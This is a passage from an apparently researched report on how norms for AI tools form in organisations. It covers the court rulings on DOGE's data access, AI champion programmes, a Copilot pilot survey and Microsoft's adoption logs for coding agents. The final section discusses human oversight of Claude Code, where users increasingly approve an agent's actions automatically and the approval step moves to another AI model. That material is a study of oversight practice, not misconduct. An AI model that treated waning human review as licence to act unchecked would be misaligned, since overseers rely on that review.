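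OPM changed its rules under pressure from a court. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access*, the agency reported that five DOGE staff remained, without access to workers' data, and that it had made permanent the security measures required by Judge Denise Cote's preliminary injunction. It asked her to dismiss the case, but she refused because the government could rescind the measures once the lawsuit ended.

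In October 2026 Cote ruled that OPM had broken the Privacy Act. SC Media's *Federal judge rules OPM access for DOGE personnel was unlawful* (2026) reports that the agency had given 20 people administrator-level access without the required privacy training and without showing that they needed it. Cote held that modernising a system does not by itself justify access to the confidential data in it. The headline of *Judge* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Fortune article, quotes her as finding that government lawyers "barely defend" the access. The ruling is the clearest judicial answer so far to the argument that a broad mission creates a broad need for access. However, it concerned personnel records, and no court has yet made a final ruling on access to the SSA's records.

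It is harder to recover data than to revoke access to it. In August 2025, Hollander remarked that "the horse has left the barn". The SSA does not know what data may still be on Cloudflare's servers. *OPM unlawfully let DOGE access sensitive federal employee data, judge rules* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs in the OPM case are still asking for the deletion of any copies that DOGE staff kept. Cote has yet to decide the remedy.

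The idea of combining records also persisted after DOGE's teams were gone. In a June opinion in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, federal judge Sooknanan (2026) wrote that several agencies had built a central database over the previous year containing citizens' Social Security numbers and citizenship status, and that Congress had created protections against this type of centralisation decades ago. The rulings on the SSA and OPM concerned particular grants of access and did not change the order on information silos.

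Lavingia was dismissed after about two months, following a magazine interview about his work, and officials declined to say whether the VA would keep using his tool. The code may have spread beyond the agency, because he had published it in late March, with Musk's approval, for others to use and improve. Meanwhile, the VA was looking for more uses of AI and hoped to expand a pilot that had processed 3% of recent disability claims in under 30 days.

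The laboratory experiments suggested that permissive early choices would outlast strict ones. At the SSA and OPM the permissive choices were largely reversed because unions sued, judges had a statute to apply, and a new commissioner reorganised his agency, not because ordinary staff drifted back to their old habits. When an employee gives an AI agent too much access to a company's files, there will often be nobody with comparable powers or reasons to object.

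There is also little sign that DOGE's habits spread to career staff. The Justice Department found no evidence that SSA employees outside the team knew about the voter agreement, and the agency learned of the Cloudflare links only from its later review. The team seems to have worked beside its colleagues without passing on its habits, so the case shows more about what powerful newcomers can do with data than about how colleagues adopt their norms.

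## Appointed AI champions in companies and a state transport department

DOGE's staff came from outside the agencies, with a presidential order behind them. Companies that want more employees to use AI usually choose willing people from their own teams, give them a title such as AI champion or ambassador, and ask them to help colleagues get started. People new to a tool will probably ask the champion what they may paste into it and how closely to check the result, so champions could easily end up setting norms. But studies of these programmes mostly measure use, and they mostly cover assistants that draft and summarise on request rather than agents.

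### What companies ask of their champions

*The AI Champion role* (2025, updated June 2026), which OpenAI publishes for its customers, describes two kinds of champion. "Leaders" run the rollout across an organisation. They coordinate the launch, clarify which uses the organisation has approved, and find out what permissions people will need. "Activators" work inside a team and help it build AI into its routine.

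OpenAI explicitly wants champions to bring AI into "the workflows and norms of their team", and to think about whole workflows rather than single prompts. A workflow covers what information goes in, what the AI produces, where a person must review or decide, and what happens to the output. For meeting notes, that might mean preparing the notes, generating a summary, pulling out decisions and follow-ups, and having somebody review the result before sharing it. The champion then turns the workflow into a template, a checklist or an agent that colleagues can use without the champion present. Colleagues who use it follow whatever review step the champion included, and have none if the champion left it out.

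Activators have little formal authority. They help colleagues adapt tools and guidance that others have approved, and pass questions about access and governance to the people responsible. Formally, administrators decide on data access and the champion influences oversight. OpenAI's description barely covers how much an agent may do without being asked.

OpenAI also has an interest in the outcome, because it sells the tools and trains its customers' champions through an online community and a private network for large customers. It tells champions to explain failures as well as successes, and to make clear that people still have to check the output. But the three benefits it expects from champions are faster adoption, useful workflows spreading through the organisation, and measurable value such as time saved. A champion who persuaded the payroll team not to use an agent would have little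 to report under any of these headings.

The American bank Citi has one of the larger networks, with more than 2,000 employees in its AI Champions and AI Accelerators programmes in 2025, by its own count. By January 2026 the number had grown to roughly 4,000, in jobs ranging from technology to risk and customer support, according to AI News' *The quiet work behind Citi’s 4,000-person internal AI rollout* (2026), which credits Business Insider with the figure. Volunteer accelerators in Hungary have helped colleagues in 18 countries take up the bank's tools since July 2025 (Citi, 2025).

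Fortune (2026) reports that, alongside its volunteer champions, Citi made AI training, particularly in writing prompts, compulsory for 175,000 staff. That is about one champion for every 44 people trained. If AI use at Citi rises, nobody outside the bank could tell how much of the rise came from the champions, the compulsory training or better tools, as with the Japanese conferencing system.

### Whether champions have time for the job

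Companies often promise champions a share of their working week and then fail to protect it. Dina (2026), in *‘When everyone’s responsible, no one is’*, an article for The Next Web, describes an operations leader whose company agreed to set aside 20% of a champion's time. A month later, the champion's manager took it back because there was more work to do. This happened in the days of robotic process automation, software that repeats fixed sequences of clicks and keystrokes, so the problem is older than language models.

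Philip Lakin, who directs AI transformation at the automation company Zapier, blamed the leadership for never really backing the plan. At Zapier, the people who drive AI work stay in their own departments but spend 30% to 40% of their time on it, and the company reduces their other duties to match. They listen to users, build things, and turn the company's goals into something the team can measure. Lakin also thinks making AI 10% of everybody's job is a mistake, since "When everyone’s responsible for something, no one’s responsible for it".

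This evidence is one anecdote and one company's account of itself. Zapier sells automation software, and it paid for Dina's travel and lodging at the retreat where he heard both. Still, the evidence fits the case of the Japanese engineers, who kept revising their rules because they had time to. A champion with no protected time will probably still answer a colleague's quick question about prompts, but checking whether last spring's advice on customer data still makes sense is much easier to put off.

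The Philadelphia Inquirer relied on volunteers rather than appointing champions, according to the Lenfest Institute's *The Philadelphia Inquirer didn’t appoint AI champions* (2026). The newspaper publicised its tools, explained how to ask for access, and told staff they could experiment without a budget of their own. A handful of people volunteered. Matt Boggie, the chief product and technology officer, said champions were easy to find "because they raise their hands". The newspaper chose them for curiosity rather than technical skill. Once they had built something useful, they showed it to colleagues sitting nearby, which Boggie says did far more for adoption than central promotion.

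Even so, managers set the limits within which the volunteers influenced which tools people used and what for. On autonomy, Boggie said the aim was to support journalists' news judgement and not to "automate all the way out to the user". Training concentrated on principles such as data security. The evidence is again one executive's view, and it comes from a friendly source, because the Lenfest Institute owns the newspaper and runs the OpenAI-supported AI programme in which the newspaper took part.

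Demonstrations of this kind depend on people being willing to show how they work, and many are not. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people in fields such as law, data science and human resources who used generative AI for work at least once a week. They learned a lot from colleagues, but some saw removing every trace of AI from their work as proof of professional skill. Xia and colleagues found that this left fewer chances to learn from one another. Hiding AI use also makes oversight harder, because people who don't know that a colleague drafted a contract with AI can't copy that colleague's way of checking it, or object if there was no checking.

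### Who wrote the rules in four software firms

Studies of software firms deal more directly with who sets the norms. *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (Calefato, Pajonk and colleagues, 2026) follows Apuliasoft, a company of about 45 people in Bari, Italy, from July 2024. At the start, the company had no rules on generative AI. Managers neither promoted nor required it, and developers chose their own tools. All 27 developers who answered the first survey had already tried generative AI, and 22 had used it on real projects.

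About a year later, the researchers interviewed the three top managers, who described one software architect as an internal evangelist. He paid for Cursor, an AI coding tool, himself, and had used it to finish in two days a major redesign that he thought would otherwise have taken three weeks. Nobody had appointed him, so he was a champion in Schön's sense, though he faced less opposition than Schön's champions did.

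The managers nonetheless made the decisions. They adopted Google's Gemini Pro for the whole company instead of the architect's favourite because it fitted the Google products they already used. Use stayed voluntary, but senior staff got higher usage limits because the managers worried that younger developers would rely on the tool too much. The managers were also writing a policy that would set out how to review AI-generated code. It would allow "vibe coding", in which a person accepts AI-written code without reviewing it closely, only for experiments and rapid prototypes. Some developers had already blamed the AI for mistakes in documentation, and the chief executive replied that "regardless of the tool used, you own your work".

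Nothing in this account suggests that the architect helped shape the policy, though his example may have persuaded the managers that the tools were worth having and then worth regulating. The chief operating officer was more worried about agents, whose actions can affect a whole codebase.

The same researchers then surveyed 154 developers at small and medium-sized Italian firms about why they meant to keep using generative AI. Expected gains in performance mattered most, followed by enjoyment and ease of use. Support from the organisation had no detectable effect. The researchers did not test the influence of colleagues, because the three survey questions about it did not measure one consistent thing and they dropped them from the model. The paper's abstract nevertheless states that social and organisational factors played no significant role. In the smaller survey at Apuliasoft, about 88%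 of the 17 respondents agreed that people whose opinions they valued recommended the tools. Whether colleagues, including champions, influence developers' intentions therefore remains an open question. The survey of 154 developers also covered only intentions to keep using AI, not rules for using it.

Neumann, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Between Policy and Practice*, studied three German organisations through 17 interviews and internal documents. They gave the organisations invented names. None of the three relied on a champion, and they governed AI quite differently:

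| Organisation | Who set the rules | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dinoco, software site of a large carmaker | Compliance staff and top management, who preferred established suppliers | Used unapproved ChatGPT in what they called their "private time" |
| GMT, about 150 employees | A formal guideline with a list of approved tools, management approval and an expert group to assess new ones | Used ChatGPT more than any other tool, though it was not approved |
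| Insight Inc., eight consultants | Nobody | Relied on personal judgement, and sometimes used private accounts for sensitive topics |

GMT had the strictest check, which required two authorised people to review any AI-generated content separately and approve it by email before anyone could use it. Neumann and colleagues call the rule unworkable because reviewing every snippet twice would delay all the work, but they did not count how often people followed it. Company policy also promised at least two training sessions a year, but interviewees either had not heard of them or said the sessions only explained the guideline.

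No enthusiast wrote the rules at any of the four firms. Either managers wrote them or nobody did, and where there were no rules each person improvised. This suggests that champions have less say over formal norms than their visibility implies, at least in software firms in Italy and Germany. Informal norms, however, could come from the developers themselves. At Dinoco, developers had an understanding, "private time", that let them send work questions to an outside service the company had not approved. In effect, they had decided a question of data access themselves, and compliance staff could not see what they sent.

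Based on the laboratory experiments, burdensome rules should fade unless somebody maintains them. Staff could not follow GMT's two-person review even on the day it took effect, so it had no time to fade. A champion close to the work might have warned the managers of this before they issued the rule.

### Copilot at the North Carolina Department of Transportation

The North Carolina Department of Transportation, which has about 11,000 employees, set limits on AI use before staff could form habits. In 2025 it gave about 175 staff from several business units Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs, for an eight-week pilot. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh surveyed them before and after the pilot for *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026). Mohamadi Hezaveh works for the department.

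Participants had to complete one or two hours of online training on how language models work, how to write prompts, data privacy and the department's policies before getting access to Copilot. The department confined Copilot to its approved Microsoft environment. It told participants not to enter confidential or personal information, not to send AI-written text outside the department without human review, and not to base policy, legal, engineering or operational decisions on Copilot without validating them. A person had to review every output before using it. The department repeated the rules in weekly training, office hours and emails.

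Data access and oversight were therefore settled, at least formally, before the first enthusiast used Copilot. Autonomy hardly came up, because participants mostly used the tool to draft, summarise and look things up. The study can show how opinions of Copilot changed but not whether people followed the norms, because Shoghli and colleagues did not measure rule-breaking.

The survey had 16 statements, four each on usefulness, ease of use, intention to use the tool, and trust. People rated statements such as "Using Microsoft 365 Copilot will improve my job performance" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). All 175 participants answered before the pilot, and 133 answered again in the final week. The researchers removed nine people who had given all 16 statements the same rating in either survey, which left 124.

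The researchers then used clustering, which groups people with similar scores, to sort the 124 participants into 35 "Skeptics", 70 "Cautiously Positive" and 19 "Champions". The Champions were the people who gave Copilot the highest scores before the pilot, when 81% of all participants had little or no experience with it. They had not been appointed and had no duty to promote anything. After the pilot, the researchers assigned each person to whichever of the three original groups their new answers most resembled.

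| Group before the pilot | Skeptics afterwards | Cautiously Positive afterwards | Champions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Skeptics | 21 | 14 | 0 |
| 70 Cautiously Positive | 8 | 53 | 9 |
| 19 Champions | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| All 124 | 31 | 78 | 15 |

Of the 19 Champions, 13 (68%) had become less enthusiastic, while 14 of the 35 Skeptics (40%) had become more enthusiastic. Shoghli and colleagues' explanation is that people who had hoped for too much ran into the tool's limits, and people who had expected little were pleasantly surprised. Participants did complain that Copilot was weak in Excel, and a much smaller share used it for data and charts than had planned to.

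### How much of the change was real

Some of this movement would have happened even if nobody had changed their mind. A survey answer reflects a person's settled opinion but also passing influences, such as a good demonstration the day before or a bad mood that morning. Many of the highest scorers on a given day happened to be pushed up by such influences, so their scores tend to be nearer the average when they answer again. The lowest scorers tend to rise for the same reason. Shoghli and colleagues do not consider this effect, known as regression to the mean.

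The size of the effect depends on *r*, the correlation between the two surveys, which is 1 if everyone keeps the same position relative to the others and 0 if the first answers don't help predict the second. If the spread of scores stays the same, a group's expected distance from the average in the second survey is *r* times its distance in the first. Before the pilot, the Champions' trust score was 1.02 points above the average. With an invented correlation of 0.6, their score would be expected to fall to about 0.61 points above the average even if the pilot disappointed none of them.

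The published figures show signs of this. Scores were about as spread out after the pilot as before, with the standard deviation going from 0.71 to 0.73 for usefulness and from 0.77 to 0.74 for trust. If enthusiasts and doubters had really converged, the spread would have narrowed. The same pattern appears when working backwards from the end of the pilot. Nine of the 15 people who counted as Champions at the end had not been Champions at the start, so someone who traced only those 15 back could claim that experience had won over 60% of enthusiasts.

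But regression to the mean probably does not explain everything, because it should shrink both extreme groups' distance from the average by roughly the same proportion. On trust, the Champions kept only 28% of their lead over the average, while the Skeptics kept 68% of their shortfall. The figures for usefulness were 37% and 71%, and those for intention to use were similar. The two groups moved back by similar proportions only on ease of use. So the Champions fell further than chance alone would suggest, and some of them were probably disappointed.

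There are other explanations for the difference, though. There were only 19 Champions, and their average score for usefulness was 4.75 out of 5, which left almost no room for it to rise. The rule that removed people who gave every statement the same rating would also have removed anyone who marked "strongly agree" throughout the second survey, as a Champion who was still fully enthusiastic might have done.

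The most reliable result is the change in average scores across all 124 people, because it does not depend on sorting them into groups. The score for usefulness fell from 3.85 to 3.62, more than chance would readily produce, while ease of use, intention and trust barely changed. Even this result has a weakness, because the first survey asked what people expected and the second asked what they had experienced. The pilot also had no comparison group that answered both surveys without getting Copilot, which would have shown how much scores drift by themselves.

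This is a reason for companies not to choose champions based on who is keenest before using the tool. Those people's enthusiasm partly reflects timing, and two months later others will be keener. Companies would choose better if they waited until people had some experience, though by then the early users may have taught their habits to others.

Among the 103 people who stayed in the same group or moved to a more favourable one, the share worried about accuracy fell from 76% to 46%, and the share worried about privacy and data from 56% to 23%. The 21 whose opinion of Copilot had dropped also worried less about both. Perhaps the department's limits worked and people saw that their fears were exaggerated. Or perhaps they got used to the tool, in which case they might also have started to check it less. Records of how often people corrected Copilot's output could have distinguished between these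 explanations.

Shoghli and colleagues suggest having Champions mentor others and demonstrate careful checking, and reminding the Champions of the verification rules so that they don't become overconfident. As with committed hospital champions, the people who trust a tool most would have to teach others to be wary of it.

### Champions whose job is caution

Some organisations appoint people to promote caution. *The Enterprise AI Playbook* (Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson, 2026), which covers 51 deployments that produced measurable value, shows why they are needed. Legal, personnel, risk and compliance staff were the most frequent source of resistance, in 35% of cases, ahead of the employees who would use the system, at 23%. The interviewees, who were executives and project leaders, called this resistance, but a compliance officer might call it part of the job. Security stopped no projects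 in the sample, and some requirements that began as obstacles later allowed projects to handle sensitive data. However, the sample excluded failed projects, so security may have stopped projects that the study did not cover.

In software firms, a security champion is a developer who looks after security within an ordinary team and links that team to the firm's security specialists. Security champions ask colleagues to spend time preventing an attack that may never come, whereas AI champions offer them something that may save time the same day.

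Haney and Lutters (2018), in *It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull*, interviewed 28 people who promote security in companies, universities, government and non-profit organisations. Most did this as their profession, rather than as an extra duty alongside software development. They said they had to earn trust before anyone would listen, be honest about risks without frightening people, and give advice that people could act on. These are the advocates' own views of what works, and the researchers did not measure whether audiences behaved more safely, so the findings can't be compared with the gains in the hospital trials.

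Becker, Parkin and Sasse (2017), in *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture*, think companies often misuse the role because they tend to look for champions who will repeat the existing policy to their colleagues. They analysed about 600 survey responses from employees of a large company and found that attitudes to security policy varied greatly between its divisions. They argue that employees who question the policy can be just as useful, because they know where it clashes with the work, and that champions should help change bad rules from below. GMT's two-person review is the kind of rule such a champion would have taken back to management. A company could do the same for agents by asking a few people in each team to report which permission prompts colleagues have stopped reading.

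Staff who promote AI ethics inside technology companies have a harder time. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed people whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development. They found that the companies' stated policies had little connection with what product teams did. The ethics staff struggled to get attention in firms organised around launching products, and to quantify their results when the company rewarded measurable goals. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the working relationships they depended on, which directly threatens any norm that rests on one person's contacts.

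Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical problems took a great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised groups. Schön's champions also risked their careers, but they could point to the invention if it worked. When an ethics worker prevents harm, there is no visible result, and the product team remembers only the delay. This may be why the same company can find thousands of volunteers to promote AI but struggle to keep a few people whose task is to slow it down.

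One way to avoid the problem is to make the same person responsible for promoting AI and managing its risks, as the US government did with its chief AI officers. But if the employer counts only active users or hours saved, time for managing risks will be cut first, just as the operations leader's champion lost the promised day a week.

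## How command-line coding agents spread among Microsoft's engineers

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses software logs to follow tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers from January to April 2026. The logs show who opened a tool, on which day, and which colleagues had opened it before them, whereas the surveys at North Carolina's transport department recorded what people thought of an AI tool. The study provides unusually good evidence on how use of an AI agent spreads, but almost none on the norms that go with it.

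The two coding agents covered here are Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. Both run from the command line, where people type instructions to the computer as text. Microsoft's engineers had already used another form of GitHub Copilot in their code editors for several years.

### Where the first push came from

Microsoft's management backed the introduction of Claude Code, giving certain divisions and individuals access through a managed programme from late 2025. Digitpatrox's *Claude Code is suddenly everywhere inside Microsoft*, a repost of a January 2026 article from The Verge, says the company asked the division behind Windows, Outlook and Teams to install it. Microsoft encouraged designers and project managers to try it even if they had never written code, and it expected software engineers to use both agents and report how they compared.

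The company also approved Claude Code for all the code of its Business and Industry Copilot teams. This decision about data access seems to have come from managers rather than from enthusiasts on those teams.

Copilot CLI was open to far more people than Claude Code, and Microsoft's engineers could get it through a preview programme before GitHub released it generally on 25 February. Murphy-Hill and colleagues therefore studied the spread of Copilot CLI alone, among engineers who had no other approved command-line agent. They left out two large divisions with broad access to Claude Code, everyone else who held or had once held a licence for it, and anyone who had used Copilot CLI before 5 January. These exclusions removed the people most likely to have championed either agent, though some of them probably still count as colleagues of the engineers studied.

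### What the researchers measured

The researchers joined the logs to personnel records and looked at two outcomes. First use was the week in which an engineer first opened Copilot CLI. Continued use was activity on at least 5 of the 14 days starting with the first use, or about half the working days in a fortnight.

For first use, they built a table with one row for each engineer in each week. The row records whether the engineer tried the tool that week, and an engineer who has tried it contributes no more rows. They then fitted a logistic model, a standard method for outcomes that either happen or don't. If *p* is the chance that someone who has not yet tried the tool does so in a given week, the model is:

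ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = week + division + personal traits + colleagues' use

The fraction on the left is the odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Because the model works with the logarithm of the odds, each term added on the right multiplies the odds.

The week term accounts for anything that affected the whole company at once, such as a holiday or general excitement about the launch. The division term accounts for lasting differences between large parts of the company. The personal traits are career stage, years at Microsoft, and how much code the engineer submitted and how often they used Copilot in their editor during the previous 13 weeks. Because the same engineer appears in many rows, the researchers adjusted their margins of error so that one person's habits don't count as many independent observations.

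Colleagues' use over the previous 14 days has three parts: the share of the engineer's regular code-review partners who used Copilot CLI, the share of engineers under the same manager's manager who did, and whether the engineer's direct manager did. The model for continued use has the same variables, but only one row for each person who tried the tool.

### From odds to chances

Colleagues' use of Copilot CLI predicted an engineer's first use better than anything else in the model. Each row below compares an engineer who had that kind of colleague using the tool with one who had none. The last column applies the result to a hypothetical engineer with a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week.

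| Who had used Copilot CLI in the past 14 days | Odds of trying it | Odds of continued use | A 2% weekly chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over a quarter of engineers under the same manager's manager | 216% higher | 66% higher | 6.1% |
| The direct manager | 82% higher | 22% higher | 3.6% |
| Over a quarter of regular review partners | 54% higher | similar rise | 3.0% |

The 6.1% comes from the odds for a 2% chance, which are 0.02 / 0.98, or 0.0204. Odds that are 216% higher are 3.16 times as large, or 0.0645. That equals a chance of 0.0645 / 1.0645, or about 6.1%. If the two engineers' weekly chances stayed at 2% and 6.1%, about 28% and 63% of such engineers would have tried the tool within 16 weeks.

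Raising the odds of an event raises its chance by about the same proportion only when the event is rare. If 40% of people who try the tool would keep using it anyway, 66% higher odds raise that share to about 53%, which is a worthwhile difference but much smaller than "66%" might suggest.

Personal traits mattered less. People who had used Copilot in their editor on more than 60 days had 83% higher odds of trying the command-line version than people who had never used the editor version. But people with any earlier experience of the editor version had 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that they had a familiar tool to go back to. As with the North Carolina enthusiasts, whose interest faded within eight weeks, being quick to try a new tool was a poor predictor of continued use. The engineers who had been submitting the most code were more likely both to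 try Copilot CLI and to continue using it.

Junior engineers had 13% to 14% lower odds of trying a command-line agent than mid-level engineers. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found a seemingly opposite pattern in ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations, where early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones. But that study measured how much people used a chat tool, while the Microsoft figure measures who tried an agent at all. One Microsoft developer thought agents suited experienced people, who can divide up the work and check the result, and doubted that juniors could use them as well. If so, a company's first agent users may differ from its first chatbot users.

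### Whether colleagues caused the spread

Murphy-Hill and colleagues call adoption "substantially social" and advise organisations to make engineers' use of the agents visible. They acknowledge that they can't separate the influence of coworkers from the tendency of similar engineers to work together, a selection problem that their statistical controls only partly address.

If a director with 40 engineers praises Copilot CLI at a Monday meeting, 12 of them might try it that week and ten more the week after. Because 30% of the group was already using the tool by the second week, the model counts the later ten's higher chance of trying it as an effect of their colleagues' use, although all 22 may have followed the director. The week term doesn't correct for this because the rest of the company did not attend the meeting. The division term doesn't either, because a division contains many such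 groups and the term stays the same from week to week. A group whose code happens to suit the tool would produce the same pattern without any meeting.

The results give some reason to suspect this. If watching a colleague work were the main cause, the link with review partners should probably be the strongest, because engineers presumably know their review partners' work well and may hardly know some of the people under their manager's manager. Instead, it was the weakest of the three. People in the same part of the hierarchy also share projects, deadlines and bosses. But an engineer may have only a few regular review partners, which makes their use a noisier signal, and large groups may also share demonstrations and chat channels that the researchers did not see.

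The researchers offer two explanations for the link with managers' own use of the tool. Engineers may have seen a manager working well with it, or may have taken the manager's use as an instruction.

The researchers repeated the analysis with two variations of the sample of engineers, and the figure for review partners stayed within a few points of 54%. They also tried looser and stricter definitions of continued use. These checks make the associations more credible but don't show what caused them. Microsoft could have tested that by randomly choosing which groups got early access, as in the hospital trials.

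Even if colleagues caused the spread, the study provides little evidence about champions. It counts people who used the tool, whether they demonstrated it every week or never mentioned it. The researchers also did not observe whether anyone saw a colleague using it, which weakens their advice about visibility. The 216% figure describes groups in which more than a quarter of engineers were already users, well past the stage of a lone enthusiast.

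### Whether peers or managers set the norm

The Microsoft figures can't show whether people follow their peers or their boss, because one manager is hard to compare with a quarter of a large group. *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) compared the influence of peers and bosses in an online experiment with UK residents.

Participants imagined being a new employee at a consulting firm who had to write a market analysis and could ask either a senior analyst or an AI tool for help. Each participant read one of eight versions of the story, assigned at random. The versions differed in whether the employee saw others use the AI tool or ask the analyst, whether those others were colleagues or a superior, and whether the employee then made the same choice or the opposite one. In every version, the client was disappointed with the report. Participants rated how much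 they regretted the decision on a five-point scale. The analysis covers the 245 people who passed an attention check and did not read the story implausibly fast.

Going against the example of others raised regret by 0.25 points. People regretted a bad result more when it came from the AI tool, by 0.89 points on average. That difference was 1.14 points where others asked the analyst and 0.62 where others used AI.

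In a study by Kornowicz and colleagues, regret was highest, at about 4.3 out of 5, among participants who imagined having used AI when everybody else asked the analyst. An early adopter whose agent makes a mistake is in much the same position. This might help explain why engineers wait until colleagues have started, though participants never chose between the options themselves.

Regret did not clearly depend on whether the example came from colleagues or a superior. It was 0.16 points higher with a superior, a gap that chance could easily produce. But the margin of error runs from about −0.04 to 0.36, so the experiment can't rule out a gap as large as the effect of breaking the norm. The average scores don't suggest that defying a superior felt worse than defying colleagues, because a superior's example went with slightly more regret even among people who had followed it.

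Kornowicz and colleagues think the superior and the coworkers in their story may have seemed too alike. They also deliberately showed only what other people did, not whether anyone approved of it. A real manager can praise, forbid and promote, so I would not read the result as evidence that managers matter no more than peers.

The experiment was about using AI and didn't ask participants about skipped checks, but the same reasoning could apply to them. An engineer who approves an agent's changes unread, in a team where everyone does, may expect to feel less to blame if something breaks, which would make the careless habit more comfortable to keep. None of the evidence here shows this effect with AI agents.

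### What the logs left out

Murphy-Hill and colleagues counted the days on which people used the agents. They did not measure permission settings, what data the agents could reach, or how carefully anyone reviewed the results. Studying how people's permission settings change as they gain experience requires different records.

The closest they came was a survey of people who had attended an internal event called Agentic Engineering Day, which drew 609 responses. One question was whether the tools demanded more oversight. The paper quotes some of the answers but doesn't tally them, and people who go to a day of demonstrations are probably keener than most. One senior developer said the agent took 10 to 15 minutes over each round of work, and "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task". Someone working this way checks the results instead of watching the agent. Another developer described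 reviewing its work for "correctness, completeness, and sanity", but neither comment shows what their teams considered normal.

The study also found that engineers who were using either agent in the first full week of January went on to merge about 24% more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted from engineers who never used them. The gain lasted for the four months of the study. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it. The finding matters indirectly for oversight, because if everybody on a team merged 24% more changes and total review time stayed the same, each change would get about 19% less of it. The researchers did not measure review time, and they name the quality of the extra work as the main open question.

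### How Microsoft ended most Claude Code licences

Shortly after the study's data end on 29 April, Microsoft announced internally that most engineers would lose Claude Code in about a month and should move to Copilot CLI. The researchers chose the 29 April cutoff because engineers moved by the company would have looked like voluntary adopters.

Microsoft pulled Claude Code licenses only six months after first opening access, and engineers had come to rely on the tool, according to Angelo (2026) in *Microsoft reports are exposing AI's real cost problem*, a Fortune article that relies on The Verge. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses*, the official reason was strategic consolidation, while sources said that a major driver was saving money before the end of the financial year. Microsoft had asked engineers to compare Claude Code with Copilot CLI, and it kept Copilot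 CLI even though that tool still lacked some of Claude Code's features and had reportedly been less popular inside the company.

Popularity is one reasonable test of the agents, and merged pull requests are another. In weeks when people used Copilot CLI, they merged 25% more pull requests than in their own weeks without it, compared with 11% more for Claude Code. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest that engineers may have used the two agents for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fitted Microsoft's way of working better. They also acknowledge that working for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, may have shaped their questions and interpretation. Nothing public shows whether their figures influenced the decision.

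In June, Microsoft also limited staff use of a new Claude model because Anthropic required data to be stored for at least 30 days (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). This rule governs what happens to data after an agent has used it, and the company set it without leaving the decision to employees who had already started using the model. In August, TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000* described efforts to rein in the heaviest users, some of whom were spending $10,000 or more a month. A champion might have held up such heavy use as an example to colleagues in January, but by August management saw it as a problem.

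By October Microsoft had cut its planned spending on Anthropic's technology, at least $1 billion for the year, by about a third. *微软将内部Claude 使用支出削减三分之一* (Sina Finance, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information, says that the cloud and AI division lowered most employees' monthly allowance from $100,000 to about $10,000. Some engineers complained that they could no longer use the models freely. Jay Parikh, whose group had tested Claude Code before the January push, was among the executives telling staff to prefer other companies' models. *Microsoft, Meta Push Staff Away From Anthropic's Claude To In-House AI Tool* (Kanchwala) reports that, according to a Microsoft spokesperson, engineers could still choose models other than the recommended ones.

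Meta achieved a larger change, mostly by nudging. Kanchwala reports that its Claude Code users fell from about 60,000 to 30,000 as the company steered them to its own tools. Earlier in the year, a Meta employee had built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by how much AI they used. The employee championed AI use but had no say over which supplier the company would pay.

These decisions show that management can overrule early users on the choice of tool, the budget and the storage of data. They provide less evidence about autonomy and oversight. According to Sina Finance, executives can now see how much AI each employee uses every day and which models they choose in GitHub Copilot. But spending records can't show whether anyone read the code. An engineer who had stopped reading Claude Code's changes could have kept that habit in Copilot CLI, even with a lower budget.

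## Who decides how much a coding agent may do unasked: settings and instruction files

Microsoft's logs showed who opened a coding agent but not how much they let it do. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code do measure this, so they bear directly on autonomy and oversight. But the studies track accounts rather than teams, so they can't show whether anyone copied a setting from a colleague.

Several parties may set the rules for a Claude Code session. Anthropic chooses the default. Users can change it in their own settings, a project can include a settings file shared by everyone working on it, and an administrator can impose managed settings on the whole organisation. The project's instruction file adds written guidance. During 2026 Anthropic changed its default from asking a person for approval to asking another AI model, partly because so many users had stopped reading the questions or switched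 them off.

### How experienced users worked when the agent asked first

Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users could permanently approve certain kinds of command, or turn on full automatic approval, which let a whole session run without prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

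Anthropic published the figures on 18 February 2026, and they cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These unusually heavy users may have been less cautious from the start, and people who disliked the agent's independence may have given up before getting that far. Anthropic also notes that its default pushed every new user towards manual approval. Some of the rise may be people eventually setting up the product as they had always wanted it.

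Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from a person's message until the agent stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary. The Decoder interprets the change less favourably in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, stressing that experienced users gave the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

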